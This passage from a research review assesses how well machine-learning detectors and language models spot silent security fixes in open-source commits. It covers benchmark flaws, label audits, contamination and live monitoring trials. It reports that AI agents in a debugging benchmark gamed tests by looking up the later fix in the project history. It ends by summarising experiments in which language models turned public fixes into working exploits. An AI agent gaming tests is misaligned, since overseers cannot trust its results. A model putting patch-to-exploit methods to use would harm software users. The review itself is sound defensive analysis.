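| Tang and colleagues, SPI-DB | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Tang and colleagues, PatchDB | 2 | 0.65 |
| Cui and colleagues | 9 | 0.47 |
| Storhaug and colleagues, random candidates | Up to 9 | Below 0.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues, unbalanced test | 25 | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| Vo and colleagues | 30 | Below 0.1 |

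The same design scored from almost zero to nearly 0.8, a wider range than most of the score gaps between detectors in these papers.

The ratio of fixes to ordinary commits in the test data explains a lot of the variation in scores. VFFinder's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary commits. Its test included only around 86,000 of them because the team could not process all of the almost 2.5 million commits the projects had produced in that period. At the same error rate, testing on all of them would have produced more than 200,000 false alarms alongside the 2,800 fixes it found, lowering its precision from 26% to about 1%.

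The choice of ordinary commits also matters. Cheng and colleagues left out any whose messages contained security-related words, because some might have been unreported fixes. This was a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it probably also removed some of the commits easiest to mistake for fixes. For their harder test, Storhaug and colleagues instead chose the ordinary commits that most resembled fixes.

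The tests also differ in whether the detector was trained on the projects it was tested on. VulFixMiner's developers tested it on projects that weren't in its training data, while Cui and colleagues trained and tested VFCionX on the same five projects. A detector can learn the conventions of a particular project, such as the names of its error-checking functions, which won't help it elsewhere. That may be acceptable for a company monitoring a few important projects with long records of past fixes, but most open-source projects have few known fixes to learn from; the median project in the VulFixMiner data had four.

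Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, since every detector is tested on the same commits. But the researchers' own detector nearly always scores highest, and they may have put more effort into tuning it than the others. The next section covers tests that remove some of these advantages and usually produce lower scores.

### Correct labels and days of warning

These studies all counted correct and incorrect labels, or the amount of code a reviewer would have to read. None measured how many days of warning a detector would have given. Zhou and colleagues say users could learn of fixes about a week early, but they took that figure from Li and Paxson's study of disclosure delays, not from their own results. Vo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained on older commits and tested on newer ones, which is closer to real monitoring, but neither group compared the date of each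 detected fix with the date of its advisory.

The detectors would cause little delay, since even Fixseeker usually needs less than a minute per commit. The warning time would depend mainly on how quickly somebody reviewed the alarms and which fixes the detector caught. Fixes that stay unannounced for months may be harder to recognise than average, particularly if the developers did not realise they had repaired a vulnerability. If so, a detector could have high recall overall and still miss many of the fixes for which early warning would be most valuable. Researchers could check this with existing data by comparing the disclosure delays of the fixes a detector finds with those of the fixes it misses.

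## Stricter tests: why the scores fall

In most of the tests that produced high scores, the detector had help it would not have with a silent fix, such as an informative commit message or training on the same project. Two re-evaluations removed much of this help. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) trained 270 models on past commits. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, every model trained on code alone missed at least 80% of the fixes. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild* (Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on fixes listed in the NVD and tested them on fixes that nobody had reported. One detector's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.09.

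Both studies have problems with their labels, and neither tested the strongest current models in a realistic setting. They are good evidence that earlier scores were too high, but weaker evidence about how well the task can be done.

### Messages that give the answer away

Loose and colleagues merged 20 public datasets and removed duplicates, which left 183,106 commits from about 8,100 projects. They ran most of their tests on two subsets of C and C++ code. The larger one has 88,687 commits and resembles the data researchers usually use. The smaller one has 35,399 commits, and only those with a CVE are labeled as fixes. About a third of the commits in each subset are fixes.

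To see what detectors rely on, the team trained CodeBERT separately on whole commits, on messages alone and on diffs alone. They also trained a simple model that only counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The table shows results on the larger subset. The "random" columns show results when commits were split randomly into training and test sets, and the "new projects" columns show results on projects absent from the training data.

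| Model and input | F1, random | F1, new projects | Fixes missed, random | Fixes missed, new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, message and diff | 0.88 | 0.76 | 39% | 69% |
| CodeBERT, message alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | 47% | 67% |
| CodeBERT, diff alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 85% | 99% |
| Word counts, diff alone | 0.62 | 0.47 | 90% | 98% |

(The last two columns apply at a false positive rate of 0.5%.)

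A model given only the commit message does almost as well as one given the whole commit, and on new projects there is no real difference. Cui and colleagues found much the same with VFCionX. Without the message, CodeBERT is only slightly better than counting words, so it seems to have learned little about what the code does.

The results for messages are also partly circular, because several of the 20 datasets contain fixes found by searching messages for security keywords or CVE numbers. A model trained on those messages can score well by relearning the search terms, which developers leave out when they want to fix a vulnerability silently. Loose and colleagues therefore used only code in the rest of their experiments.

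### Familiar projects

A random split puts commits from the same project in both the training and test data. In the larger subset, 35 projects supply three quarters of the commits, and the share of fixes varies a lot between projects. A model can improve its score by recognising a project from its function names and coding style, then basing its predictions on that project's usual share of fixes.

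Loose and colleagues prevented this by keeping all commits from a project and its forks (separately maintained copies) together. The F1 of the code-only models fell by 16 to 28%. The word-counting model lost about a quarter of its score, which suggests that much of the lost advantage came from project vocabulary.

A random split overstates performance even for a company that follows a few projects and can train on their history, because it lets the model train on commits made after the ones in the test. When the commits were split by date instead, CodeBERT's F1 on diffs fell to 0.43. Loose and colleagues warn against reading this drop as proof that fixes change over time. They moved a fixed-size window through the dataset's history, training and testing a new model at each position, and F1 ranged from 0.62 down to 0.29 depending only on the dates. The later windows contained more unfamiliar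 projects and fewer commits with advisories, perhaps because advisories for some recent fixes had not yet been published.

### A limit on false alarms

Because F1 depends on how many ordinary commits the tester includes, Loose and colleagues also used a measure unaffected by that number. They set each detector's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of ordinary commits, then counted the fixes it missed. In the invented project from the first section, a detector with this cutoff that missed 80% of fixes would find four of the 20 and raise up to 50 false alarms a year.

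The best result came from Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight coding model with 80 billion parameters, about 640 times as many as CodeBERT. On CVE-linked fixes in new projects, it had an F1 of 0.70 and missed 81%. Training it on the full collection, which added CVE-linked fixes in other programming languages, raised the F1 to 0.73 and lowered the share missed to 80%. The extra capacity clearly helped, since the smaller models hardly beat word counts. Reading longer diffs did not seem to matter, because the results barely changed when the team cut the input from 16,384 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) to 512.

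Loose and colleagues also tested whether more of the surrounding code would help. They replaced the few neighbouring lines that a normal diff shows, relevant or not, with statements from the same function that affect the changed lines or depend on them. No model improved consistently.

RepoSPD, the graph-based detector from the previous section, also draws on code from other files. On CVE-linked fixes, its F1 was 0.66, versus 0.59 for the smaller model it builds on. But at the 0.5% limit it missed 91% of them, the same as word counts. Qwen3-Coder-Next did better on both measures with the plain diff. Building RepoSPD's graphs for the larger subset took more than 5,200 hours of processor time and failed for 15 to 23% of the commits.

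### Wrong labels and missing evidence

To check the labels, security experts examined 200 commits from the larger subset, split equally among ordinary commits, fixes with a CVE and fixes without one. Two experts judged each commit, and a third settled the 11 disagreements. They used two definitions of a fix. The looser one required the change to address a security-related pattern, and the strict one also required that an attacker could plausibly exploit that pattern.

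| Label in the dataset | Correct, strict definition | Correct, looser definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commit | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Fix with a CVE | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Fix without a CVE | 28.8% | 66.7% |

One of the wrongly labelled fixes was in Varnish, a program that speeds up websites. The old code cleared too little of a block of memory. This looks like a classic security bug, but it was harmless because the program resets all of that memory before every use.

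This matters particularly for silent fixes, because many have no CVE and researchers who want examples of those have to use the least reliable labels. Leaving out fixes without a CVE gives cleaner data but over-represents publicised flaws in large, well-audited projects. Loose and colleagues say that success on their CVE-linked subset would not show that a model can detect silent fixes. They argue that the model would still be useful because it could flag a fix in the weeks before its advisory.

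The team then examined a sample of Qwen3-Coder-Next's mistakes, including 50 missed fixes from each subset. In the larger subset, most of the apparent misses were correct answers marked wrong because of labelling errors. In the CVE-linked subset, 54% of the misses had no decisive sign of a security problem in the diff. With only 50 cases, the true share of misses without one could be about 40% to 68%.

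A fix to Heimdal, a program for logging in to networks, shows how this can happen. The developers corrected a check in one function to prevent a crash in another. The commit did not touch that second function, so a reader who saw only the diff would not see the dangerous line. The experts spent most of their time looking for this kind of context.

The audit also makes the 80% figure harder to interpret, because it found that 7.6% of the supposedly ordinary commits were fixes. Suppose a perfect detector gave these hidden fixes the same range of scores as the labelled ones. Each hidden fix it flagged would count as a false alarm, so to keep false alarms to 0.5% of "ordinary" commits, it could flag only about one in 15 of the hidden fixes. The same cutoff would catch only about one in 15 of the labelled fixes, so the detector would appear to miss 93% of them. A detector that had only learned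 which fixes tend to get labels could score better.

The distortion may be much smaller, because the 7.6% comes from about five commits and hidden fixes may be harder to recognise than those with a CVE. Loose and colleagues acknowledge that such errors make their measure conservative. Still, 80% is not a good estimate of the share of real fixes the best model would miss. The comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models were tested against the same labels.

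### Fixes that nobody reported

Loose and colleagues tested detectors on new projects, but most of their reliable examples were fixes with a CVE. Irsan and colleagues asked whether a detector trained on reported fixes would recognise unreported ones. Their main test used 784 fixes from *JavaVFC*, a collection that Bui, Tun and colleagues (2024) assembled from public Java projects. Other tests used two collections of C and C++ fixes.

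They trained two kinds of detector on Java fixes from the NVD. One was CodeBERT, trained on the CoLeFunDa data, and the other was GRAPE, a 2024 detector that represents code as a graph and ignores commit messages. They also trained several models on MoreFixes, a much larger collection of NVD fixes in 81 languages. The table gives the results for Java, with NVD fixes first and unreported fixes second.

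| Detector | Training data | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, code only | NVD fixes in Java | 0.91 to 0.09 | 85% to 5% |
| CodeBERT, message and code | NVD fixes in Java | 0.93 to 0.20 | 93% to 11% |
| GRAPE, code only | NVD fixes in Java | 0.79 to 0.44 | 82% to 39% |
| CodeBERT | MoreFixes | 0.71 to 0.44 | 84% to 44% |
| UniXcoder | MoreFixes | 0.70 to 0.46 | 79% to 87% |

The first four detectors found a much smaller share of the unreported fixes. The mix of commits in the test does not affect this share, known as recall, so it cannot explain the drop.

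UniXcoder, a model similar to CodeBERT, found a larger share of the unreported fixes than of the reported ones, but its F1 fell because it raised more false alarms. Part of that fall may come from the mix of commits in the test. Irsan and colleagues describe using equal numbers of fixes and ordinary commits for the models trained on MoreFixes. But UniXcoder's precision of 32% and recall of 87% are impossible with equal numbers, because the false alarms would outnumber the ordinary commits. The test must have had more ordinary commits than fixes, which lowers precision whether the fixes are reported or unreported. The same problem affects some of the other results, including those for C and C++.

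CodeBERT's starting score of 0.91 is also surprisingly high. To reach it, the model must have found 85% of the fixes while wrongly flagging at most about 1% of ordinary commits. In the tests by Loose and colleagues, the same model with the same kind of input found only about 15% when false alarms were limited to 0.5%, even on familiar projects. The programming languages differ, but something about the Java data probably made it unusually easy. If so, the fall to 0.09 partly reflects an inflated starting point. GRAPE's fall from 0.79 to 0.44 may be a better guide to how much a detector's score drops between reported and unreported fixes.

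### Why reported fixes are different

Irsan and colleagues give several reasons why training on the NVD might not prepare a detector for other fixes. Using only the commit message, a simple classifier correctly identified whether a fix came from MoreFixes or JavaVFC 84% of the time. Its most useful clues included the words "merge", "reported", "signed" and "cve". About 15% of the MoreFixes commits name the CVE in the message, so researchers are training detectors for silent fixes on many examples that openly disclose the vulnerability.

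MoreFixes and JavaVFC also seem to contain different kinds of flaws. The most common named type in MoreFixes is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets hostile code into a web page. Poor input checking is second. Two annotators classified 50 JavaVFC fixes and most often found poor management of resources, such as memory or locks, and poor error handling. A detector trained on MoreFixes would have relatively few examples of these flaws to learn from.

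Some NVD links also point to the wrong change. About 12% of the MoreFixes commits are merges, which combine work from separate versions of the code. One merge altered several hundred files, and the repair was a small part of it. Removing commits like this raised CodeBERT's F1 on unreported fixes slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58, but lowered its F1 on NVD fixes from 0.71 to 0.66. A model can therefore score higher on the usual benchmark while doing worse at the task the benchmark is supposed to represent.

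Differences between projects explain only part of the gap. For 32 projects that appear in both collections, the team trained CodeBERT on the reported fixes and tested it on the unreported ones. F1 still fell from 0.68 to 0.59, a much smaller drop than in the main Java tests.

### Whether the unreported fixes were silent

The fixes in JavaVFC never reached the NVD, but many were not silent, because their developers described the problem openly in the commit message. Bui and colleagues built the dataset by searching the commit messages of 34,321 projects for security-related terms, such as "denial of service", "SQL injection" and "infinite loop", and then checking a sample of the matches by hand. They note that this misses fixes whose messages contain none of the terms.

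This weakens a recommendation by Irsan and colleagues. They found that CodeBERT did better on JavaVFC with messages than without (0.20 compared with 0.09) and concluded that detectors for silent fixes should use both messages and code. But every fix in the test was selected because its message contained a suspicious term. We can therefore infer little from the result about fixes with neutral messages, which are the reason detectors such as CoLeFunDa leave messages out.

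The two C and C++ collections don't solve the problem. The one covering FFmpeg and QEMU also started from a keyword search. For the other, which is part of PatchDB, researchers looked for commits that closely resembled known NVD fixes and had experts check them. This avoids keywords but favours fixes that look like reported ones.

It is also unclear how many of the JavaVFC fixes repaired real vulnerabilities. In the first round of checking, the three annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the search terms, the score rose to 0.74. The message of one commit to Apache Doris, a database, mentions a "potential deadlock", in which two operations could each hold a lock that the other needed and the database would stop. The developers treated this as an ordinary bug, but Irsan and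 colleagues count it as a vulnerability because an attacker might be able to trigger it deliberately.

That may be right, but the strict and looser definitions disagree on cases like this. In the audit by Loose and colleagues, more than half of the fixes without a CVE that met the looser definition failed the strict one. If JavaVFC is similar, a detector trained on the NVD may have rejected some of its fixes because they were not much like vulnerabilities. Whether those rejections count as errors depends on the user. A company that installs updates automatically loses little by treating a deadlock as a security problem, while one that sends every alarm to an expert may prefer not to be alerted to it.

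### Adding hand-labelled fixes

Irsan and colleagues also tried a remedy: adding some of the JavaVFC fixes to the training data. When they added all 627 fixes set aside for training, CodeBERT's F1 on the remaining JavaVFC fixes rose from 0.56 to 0.78. This was a large gain from a small addition, since MoreFixes already contained more than 31,000 fixes. CodeBERT's F1 on NVD fixes hardly changed (0.71 before and 0.70 after).

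The paper also reports that just 100 hand-labelled fixes raised F1 by 15%, from 0.44 to 0.51. This comparison appears to be a mistake. The 0.44 matches the model's score on the whole of JavaVFC, while the 0.51 comes from the smaller set held back for testing. On that smaller set, the model scored 0.56 with no added fixes, so adding 100 lowered the score. Adding 300 raised it to 0.60, and adding 500 raised it to 0.65.

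Even the larger gain is uncertain. The test contained only about 76 fixes, and Irsan and colleagues split JavaVFC by date, not by project, so CodeBERT may have benefited from training on code from the same projects. Bui and colleagues found that six versions of the same Android code supplied 18% of the commits across JavaVFC and a larger, automatically labelled collection. Similar fixes in related projects could make a test easier, so Loose and colleagues kept forks together when splitting their data.

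The results also differ on whether it helps to train on fixes without a CVE. When Loose and colleagues added such fixes to the training data for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the model went from missing 81% of CVE-linked fixes to missing as many as 90%. Their additions were mostly unchecked and often wrong, whereas people had checked the ones from JavaVFC. The test sets also differed, since one contained only CVE-linked fixes and the other only unreported ones. A few hundred carefully checked examples may therefore help more than tens of thousands of doubtful ones, but nobody has tested this on fixes with neutral messages.

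### The language models in the tests

Irsan and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose language models on the JavaVFC commits without training them for the task. The best, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 0.11 because it found only 6% of the fixes. The team concluded that the models were no better than guessing.

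This is hard to accept because the models were asked whether they detected a security vulnerability, not whether the commit fixed one. A model that recognized a fix could still answer "no" because the new code was safe. The results look consistent with this. OpenAI's o3-mini very rarely answered "yes", but when it did, it was right 81% of the time, which is much better than guessing.

The models were also small or old. Four had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the three from OpenAI date from early 2025. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 47% drew conclusions about other models, often larger ones, without testing them. A poor score for GPT-4.1 on a badly worded question is almost no evidence about the models available at the end of 2026.

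Loose and colleagues asked a larger model, GLM-4.7 (355 billion parameters), a clearer question. Without special training, it scored 0.61 on the CVE-linked subset, about the same as the small trained models and below Qwen3-Coder-Next. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score slightly.

### Models that already know the answer

Loose and colleagues found a different problem when they tested some of the leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly named the correct CVE or the commit's identifier when given only a diff and no web access, though the researchers don't say how often. A diff does not contain its CVE number, so the model must have learned the connection during training.

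Large language models are trained on public text and code, which can include the project's source, the commit itself and later advisories that explain what the commit fixed. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination. Advisories distort a test most because they contain the answer. A high score on old commits could then mean that the model can recognise security fixes, or that its training data described these particular ones. Only the first ability would help with early warning. For this reason, Loose and colleagues treat their results for all the large models as upper limits.

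The problem is widespread in security research. Evertz and colleagues found that training data had leaked into the test, or probably had, in 65% of the papers they reviewed. They also tested models that look for vulnerable code, a related task, and found that including 20% of the test examples in the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

Irsan and colleagues looked for contamination and found none. Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, scored 0.45 on commits from before its training data ended and 0.47 on later ones. But this test could not have detected the most serious kind of contamination, where a model has learned from advisories about the fixes, because the JavaVFC fixes were unreported and generally had no advisories.

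The obvious solution is to test models only on fixes newer than their training data. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerable Java code, similarly separates CVEs published before a model's cutoff date from those published afterwards. For detecting fixes, the CVE's publication date is not quite enough, because a project may have committed the fix and discussed the flaw months earlier, and the model may have trained on that discussion.

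There may also be too few recent examples for this check. Loose and colleagues could not run it on GLM-4.7 because their CVE-linked subset contained only 18 fixes from after the model's cutoff. Old commits therefore cannot show that a leading model would have recognised a fix in advance. More convincing evidence would come from running a model on new commits, recording its judgements, and waiting to see which later receive advisories.

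### Agents with the whole repository

Neither study tested a current leading model working as an agent with access to the whole repository. This omission matters because more than half of the misses that Loose and colleagues examined in the CVE-linked subset had no decisive sign in the diff. An agent could open the function where the crash would occur, check whether an attacker can control the input, and look for a safeguard elsewhere, much as the experts did during the audit. Loose and colleagues suggest exploring agents in future work.

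The earlier studies of agents have the same gap. Han and colleagues' agents could not open other files. Storhaug and colleagues told their agents which CVE to look for and used only open-weight models.

Extra context did not help in the tests by Loose and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about agents but not strong evidence against them. A fixed procedure chose the additional code before the model ran, whereas an agent can decide what to look at next based on what it has already found. It is unknown whether that would bring the false positive rate low enough on commits that nobody has described yet.

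Access to a repository gives agents another way to cheat. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose faults in programs that run across several machines, found agents searching the project's history for the later commit that fixed the fault. Its checks flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts (28%). With all later commits removed, the checks flagged four. In a test of fix detection, the later history could include release notes that name the CVE.

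Storhaug and colleagues avoided this by showing their agents only the code from before each commit. They also watched for agents that reached a verdict without looking up the CVE, which could mean the model had learned the answer in training, but this check can't be used on a silent fix.

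## What monitoring of live repositories has shown

Running a detector on new commits avoids some of these problems, because no advisory exists yet that a model could have memorised. Companies and researchers have published only a few such trials. Their detectors found hundreds of fixes for vulnerabilities that had no public advisory, but usually with help from commit messages or human reviewers. In the trial with the clearest record of timing, the detector gave an average of two days' warning.

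Sharma (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Identify Security Issues in Open-Source Libraries*, reported results from a system that had run for more than three months at the security company SourceClear. Zhou and Sharma had described the system a year earlier. Dunlap (2024), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Information Using Automated Analysis*, searched recent commits in npm, PyPI, Maven and Go packages. *Silent Taint-Style Vulnerability Fixes Identification* (2024) introduces the detector EarlyVulnFix and includes a small trial on recent commits. Lim (2026), in *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*, described three months of a public tracker that uses a language model. The table also includes VulFixMiner, which was tested on old commits but with a realistic share of fixes.

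| Trial | Screened | Alerts | Confirmed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourceClear | Commits and bug reports, over three months | – | 349 undisclosed vulnerabilities | – |
| VulFixMiner | 143,989 old commits | 577 with no matching label | 29 of the 82 checked | None (old commits) |
| Dunlap | More than 900,000 recent commits | 513 | 382 | Not measured |
| EarlyVulnFix | 700 recent commits | – | 3 | Before the security release |
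| Lim | Ten projects, three months | 152 | 47 matched to CVEs | 35 early, by 2 days on average |

### SourceClear and Veracode

SourceClear, now part of Veracode, sold access to a database of vulnerabilities in open-source libraries. The company ran models on commit messages and bug reports from thousands of projects. Sharma reports that the models had a precision of 83% and a recall of 74% in production.

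These results are strong, but the system's keyword filter had already removed fixes with neutral commit messages. Veracode's researchers labelled about 12,000 commits that had passed this filter and found that 10.5% concerned a vulnerability, according to *Machine Learning at SourceClear*. That is about 60 times the share of known fixes in one large collection of unfiltered Java commits.

A later Veracode paper, *A Machine Learning Approach for Vulnerability Curation* (Chen, Santosa and colleagues, 2020), reports much lower precision for the same approach. The older commit model had 34% precision and 72% recall. The new system, which also uses the code and the developer's username, reached 69% precision at the same recall. The 83% and 34% figures probably come from different data, but the gap shows that a single precision figure is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

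Chen and colleagues also use a broader definition of success. One of their examples of a vulnerability-related commit only updates a project to a newer version of someone else's library, and its message contains the words "includes security fixes". Flagging that commit is useful for a database, but it is weak evidence of an ability to recognise silent fixes.

Production use also revealed that a newly trained set of models had learned to rely on the year of a bug report, a fault that an ordinary benchmark could easily miss. The models flagged reports dated 2019 as vulnerability-related, but mostly rejected the same reports when the team changed the date to 2017 or 2018. The team found the problem by checking how much the new models' correct answers differed from those of the models already in use, and then removed dates from the input.

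Veracode reports that 87% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities in its database and 78% of those in Go had no CVE, and credits its models with finding all of the ones in Go. This is good evidence that monitoring can find unreported vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that it gives early warning, because many of them may never get a public advisory, and a database company benefits from finding a fix even years after it was made.

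### What human analysts still decide

At Veracode, models flag items for security researchers, who decide which ones enter the database. Two or three researchers spent more than a year labelling the first round of data, which came from sources including 20,447 code repositories. After that, they reviewed only flagged items. Chen and colleagues accept that this misses some vulnerabilities. It also makes recall hard to measure, since nobody reads the rejected items.

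A detector can still leave people with many commits to check. An industry partner used the detector described in *SPI* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2021) on 298,917 commits from 410 C libraries. It ruled out just over half, leaving about 148,000 for people to check. To build the training data, four security researchers had spent 600 working hours on about 40,000 commits, or less than a minute each. At that speed, checking the remaining commits would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A careful check could take much longer, since the experts in the audit by Loose and colleagues often had to search for evidence outside the diff.

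There is little public information about other companies. Nguyen, Vu and Vo (2023), in *VFFINDER*, name Huawei, Veracode, Mend and Snyk as companies that monitor open-source commits to give customers early warnings, but report no results from them. Zhou, Siow and colleagues instead describe Snyk and WhiteSource, as Mend was then called, as following public vulnerability databases. Both accounts may be right, since a company can monitor commits and follow databases. Imtiaz and colleagues found that Snyk's database contains many vulnerabilities without a CVE, which suggests that Snyk looks beyond official records.

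Huawei researchers helped develop VulFixMiner and CoLeFunDa, but the VulFixMiner paper presents continuous monitoring as a possible use, not as a service Huawei already ran. Irsan and colleagues write that companies with vulnerability databases employ security researchers who use models to help monitor repositories. None of these sources describes a company that lets a model publish a database entry without human review.

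According to the abstract of its BSidesSF talk, *using ai to discover silently patch vulnerabilities in open source* (2025), the security company Aikido used two language models to monitor changelogs, the lists of changes that projects publish with their releases, and engineers verified the results. They found more than 600 vulnerabilities, most of which had never been reported. A quarter were of high or critical severity. A changelog usually appears later than the commit, so this method gives less warning. The difference may be small, because the longer delay in the data of Imtiaz and colleagues came after the release.

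### Warnings that disappear

A static analysis tool searches code for risky patterns without running it. Dunlap compared the warnings from such tools before and after each commit. If a warning disappears, the commit may have fixed a flaw. This method needs neither a commit message nor a model trained on past fixes.

For example, a developer working on TensorFlow Models, a collection of machine-learning code, switched to a safer version of a function that could run hostile code hidden in a settings file. The project accepted the change in January 2021 and released it almost four months later, without an advisory. Another project, Django Tastypie, had made nearly the same change years earlier and published an advisory urging users to upgrade.

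For the main search, Dunlap took the last ten commits from each of 104,121 projects, plus up to 1,000 commits from each of 1,980 projects that many others depend on. The first comparison produced almost 11,000 apparent fixes. Many were errors in the code-scanning platform's records, where a warning could vanish for one commit and return in the next. After Dunlap excluded cases where the commit had not changed the flagged file, 513 remained. A manual review classified 237 as silent fixes, 145 as announced fixes and 131 as false alarms, so about three quarters were real fixes.

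Most of the false alarms came from developers reorganising their code. One project produced 21 of them by moving code to another repository.

Dunlap calls a fix silent if it appears in neither a changelog nor a CVE, even if the developer describes the problem openly in the commit message. For one such fix, in node-tar, a JavaScript package with almost 19 million weekly downloads, the developer wrote that the old code might let an attacker slow a program to a halt. A message-based detector or an attentive reader could also have spotted that fix.

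A separate test on known vulnerabilities suggests that the method would also find fewer than one fix in ten. The static analysis tools had detected only 8 to 14% of the original flaws, and when a tool had given the right warning, the warning disappeared after the fix only about 65% of the time. The method's alerts are fairly reliable because it searches for a narrow set of patterns.

Engineers at PyUp, which maintains a database of vulnerable Python packages, checked the findings from an earlier version of the search and added 55 projects to the database. Dunlap gave developers 30 days' notice before publishing the later findings and left out two cases at their request.

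EarlyVulnFix has an even narrower scope, looking only for fixes to flaws that let an attacker's input reach a sensitive operation without proper checks. In 700 commits from seven projects, it found three fixes before the corresponding security releases. These three cases show that detection before a release is possible, but they are too few to tell how often it would succeed.

### A public tracker with a language model

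Lim's tracker, Vulnerability Spoiler Alert, comes closest to a real test of early warning. It covers ten open-source projects and uses a language model to judge whether each new commit fixes a vulnerability. Lim then compares its findings with CVEs published later. The tracker ran only intermittently because of the cost, which fell from about $10 a week to about $5.

Of the tracker's 152 findings, 47 matched a CVE and 41 were false alarms. A separate AI agent judged the other 64 to be real. Precision was 31% if only the CVE matches count, and 73% if the agent was right about all 64. Lim does not report how many commits the tracker screened or how many fixes it missed, so its recall and false positive rate are unknown.

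The tracker found 35 of the 47 before their CVEs appeared, an average of two days earlier. The longest warning was almost 27 days, for a flaw in the web framework Next.js. The average for the other 34 was a little over a day. The warning for a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, was about 30 minutes.

Two days is far below the 16.7-day median in the Delft thesis, partly because Lim was stricter about when a fix became public. At first, Lim counted from the date a developer wrote the patch. For one fix in the web framework Rails, this gave more than 300 days of warning, although the patch had reached the main public code less than two days before the CVE. The same problem with Git dates could also inflate the older estimates.

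The two-day average warning may also be too low. The monitoring covered only three months, so any fix that takes longer to announce has no CVE yet and cannot count as an early detection. Some of the 64 findings that only the agent confirmed could have the longest warnings. The ten projects may also disclose fixes faster than most.

The model could read commit messages, which sometimes made the task very easy. One message from the web framework Django started with "Fixed CVE-2026-5766", which a simple text search would have found. Lim reports that most false alarms occurred when the message gave no useful clue and the model had to rely on the diff. The tracker therefore performed worst on truly silent fixes, as detectors did in the benchmarks.

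### Counting the false alarms

The complete Java dataset behind VulFixMiner contains 1,436 known fixes and 839,682 other commits. At that ratio, 100,000 commits would include about 171 fixes. The table shows what a detector would produce at that ratio, and in a collection where 1% of commits are fixes, if it found 20% of the fixes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other commits. Those rates are roughly the best code-only result from Loose and colleagues.

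| Per 100,000 commits | 0.17% are fixes | 1% are fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 171 | 1,000 |
| Fixes found | 34 | 200 |
| False alarms | 499 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 6%, or one in 16 | 29%, or two in seven |

The second column is there because many real fixes have no label. One that VulFixMiner found was in Spring, a popular Java framework. The linked bug report said openly that the change would prevent two kinds of attack, but the fix had no CVE.

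The expert review of VulFixMiner's alerts gives a rough idea of how many such fixes there are. If the 35% confirmation rate in the experts' sample holds for all 577 unlabelled alerts, about 200 were real fixes. Adding them to the 495 labelled fixes raises the share of fixes in the test from 0.34% to about 0.48%. The true share would be higher, because VulFixMiner must have missed some unlabelled fixes. One percent is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured the true share.

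Finding more fixes alone would still leave most alerts wrong. At the lower share, if a detector found all 171 fixes but still flagged 0.5% of ordinary commits, only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct. For half its alerts to be correct at 20% recall, it could flag no more than about 0.03% of ordinary commits, or one in 3,000.

The live trials had better precision than this largely because they made the problem easier. SourceClear removed commits without security-related words, Dunlap looked for only a few kinds of flaw, and Lim's model had access to the commit messages. Newer models may also be better at judging code, but Lim's results don't separate fixes with informative messages from the rest, so we can't tell from them how much better.

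False alarms also take time to check. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alert (an invented figure), the 533 alerts in the first column would take about 133 hours, or nearly four hours for each real fix. In the second column, the total rises to 174 hours, but the time per real fix drops to less than an hour.

### Speed and reliability

Detectors are already fast enough to alert a company within minutes of a fix becoming public, if the company checks for new commits continuously. Nguyen and colleagues report that VFFinder classifies a commit in one or two seconds.

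An alert is useful only once somebody trusts it enough to act. The typical warning is two days, so a two-day review queue would use up all of it. The 30-minute warning for nginx would probably have run out before an analyst looked at the alert. Slow review matters much less for fixes that stay unannounced for months, provided the detector flags them.

Lim first checked every finding by hand, but could not keep up even with ten projects, and now relies on the AI agent's verdicts. This removes most of the delay, but makes the warnings only as reliable as the agent. Lim reviewed some of the agent's work before deciding to trust it, but did not publish an error rate.

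Cutting the time per commit from a minute to a second saves 59 seconds, while halving the number of false alarms could take days off the review queue.

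## Experiments that turn published fixes into attacks

To exploit a silent fix, an attacker has to notice that a commit repairs a security flaw, then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw on machines without the fix. A model may be good at one step and bad at the other, and most experiments have tested only one. In an October 2026 experiment, an open-weight model appears to have done both. It broke into six successive versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

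Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng studied how to turn patches into exploits in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). The early work on noticing fixes is *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), in which Barth, Li, Rubinstein and Song searched Firefox's public commits for unreleased security fixes. Two teams recently ran experiments with language models. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested Anthropic's models in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026). *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) describes the October experiment, which Ament, Edelman and Barry ran at the research organisation Epoch AI.

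| Experiment | Who picked out the fixes | Who wrote the exploits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumley and colleagues, Microsoft programs | Microsoft, by issuing updates | An automatic tool | Exploits for five programs |
| Barth and colleagues, Firefox 3 | A trained model, plus a reader of two commits a day | Nobody | Five more months of exposure in an eight-month period |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox's JavaScript engine | The researchers | Claude Mythos Preview | Exploits for 8 of 18 flaws |
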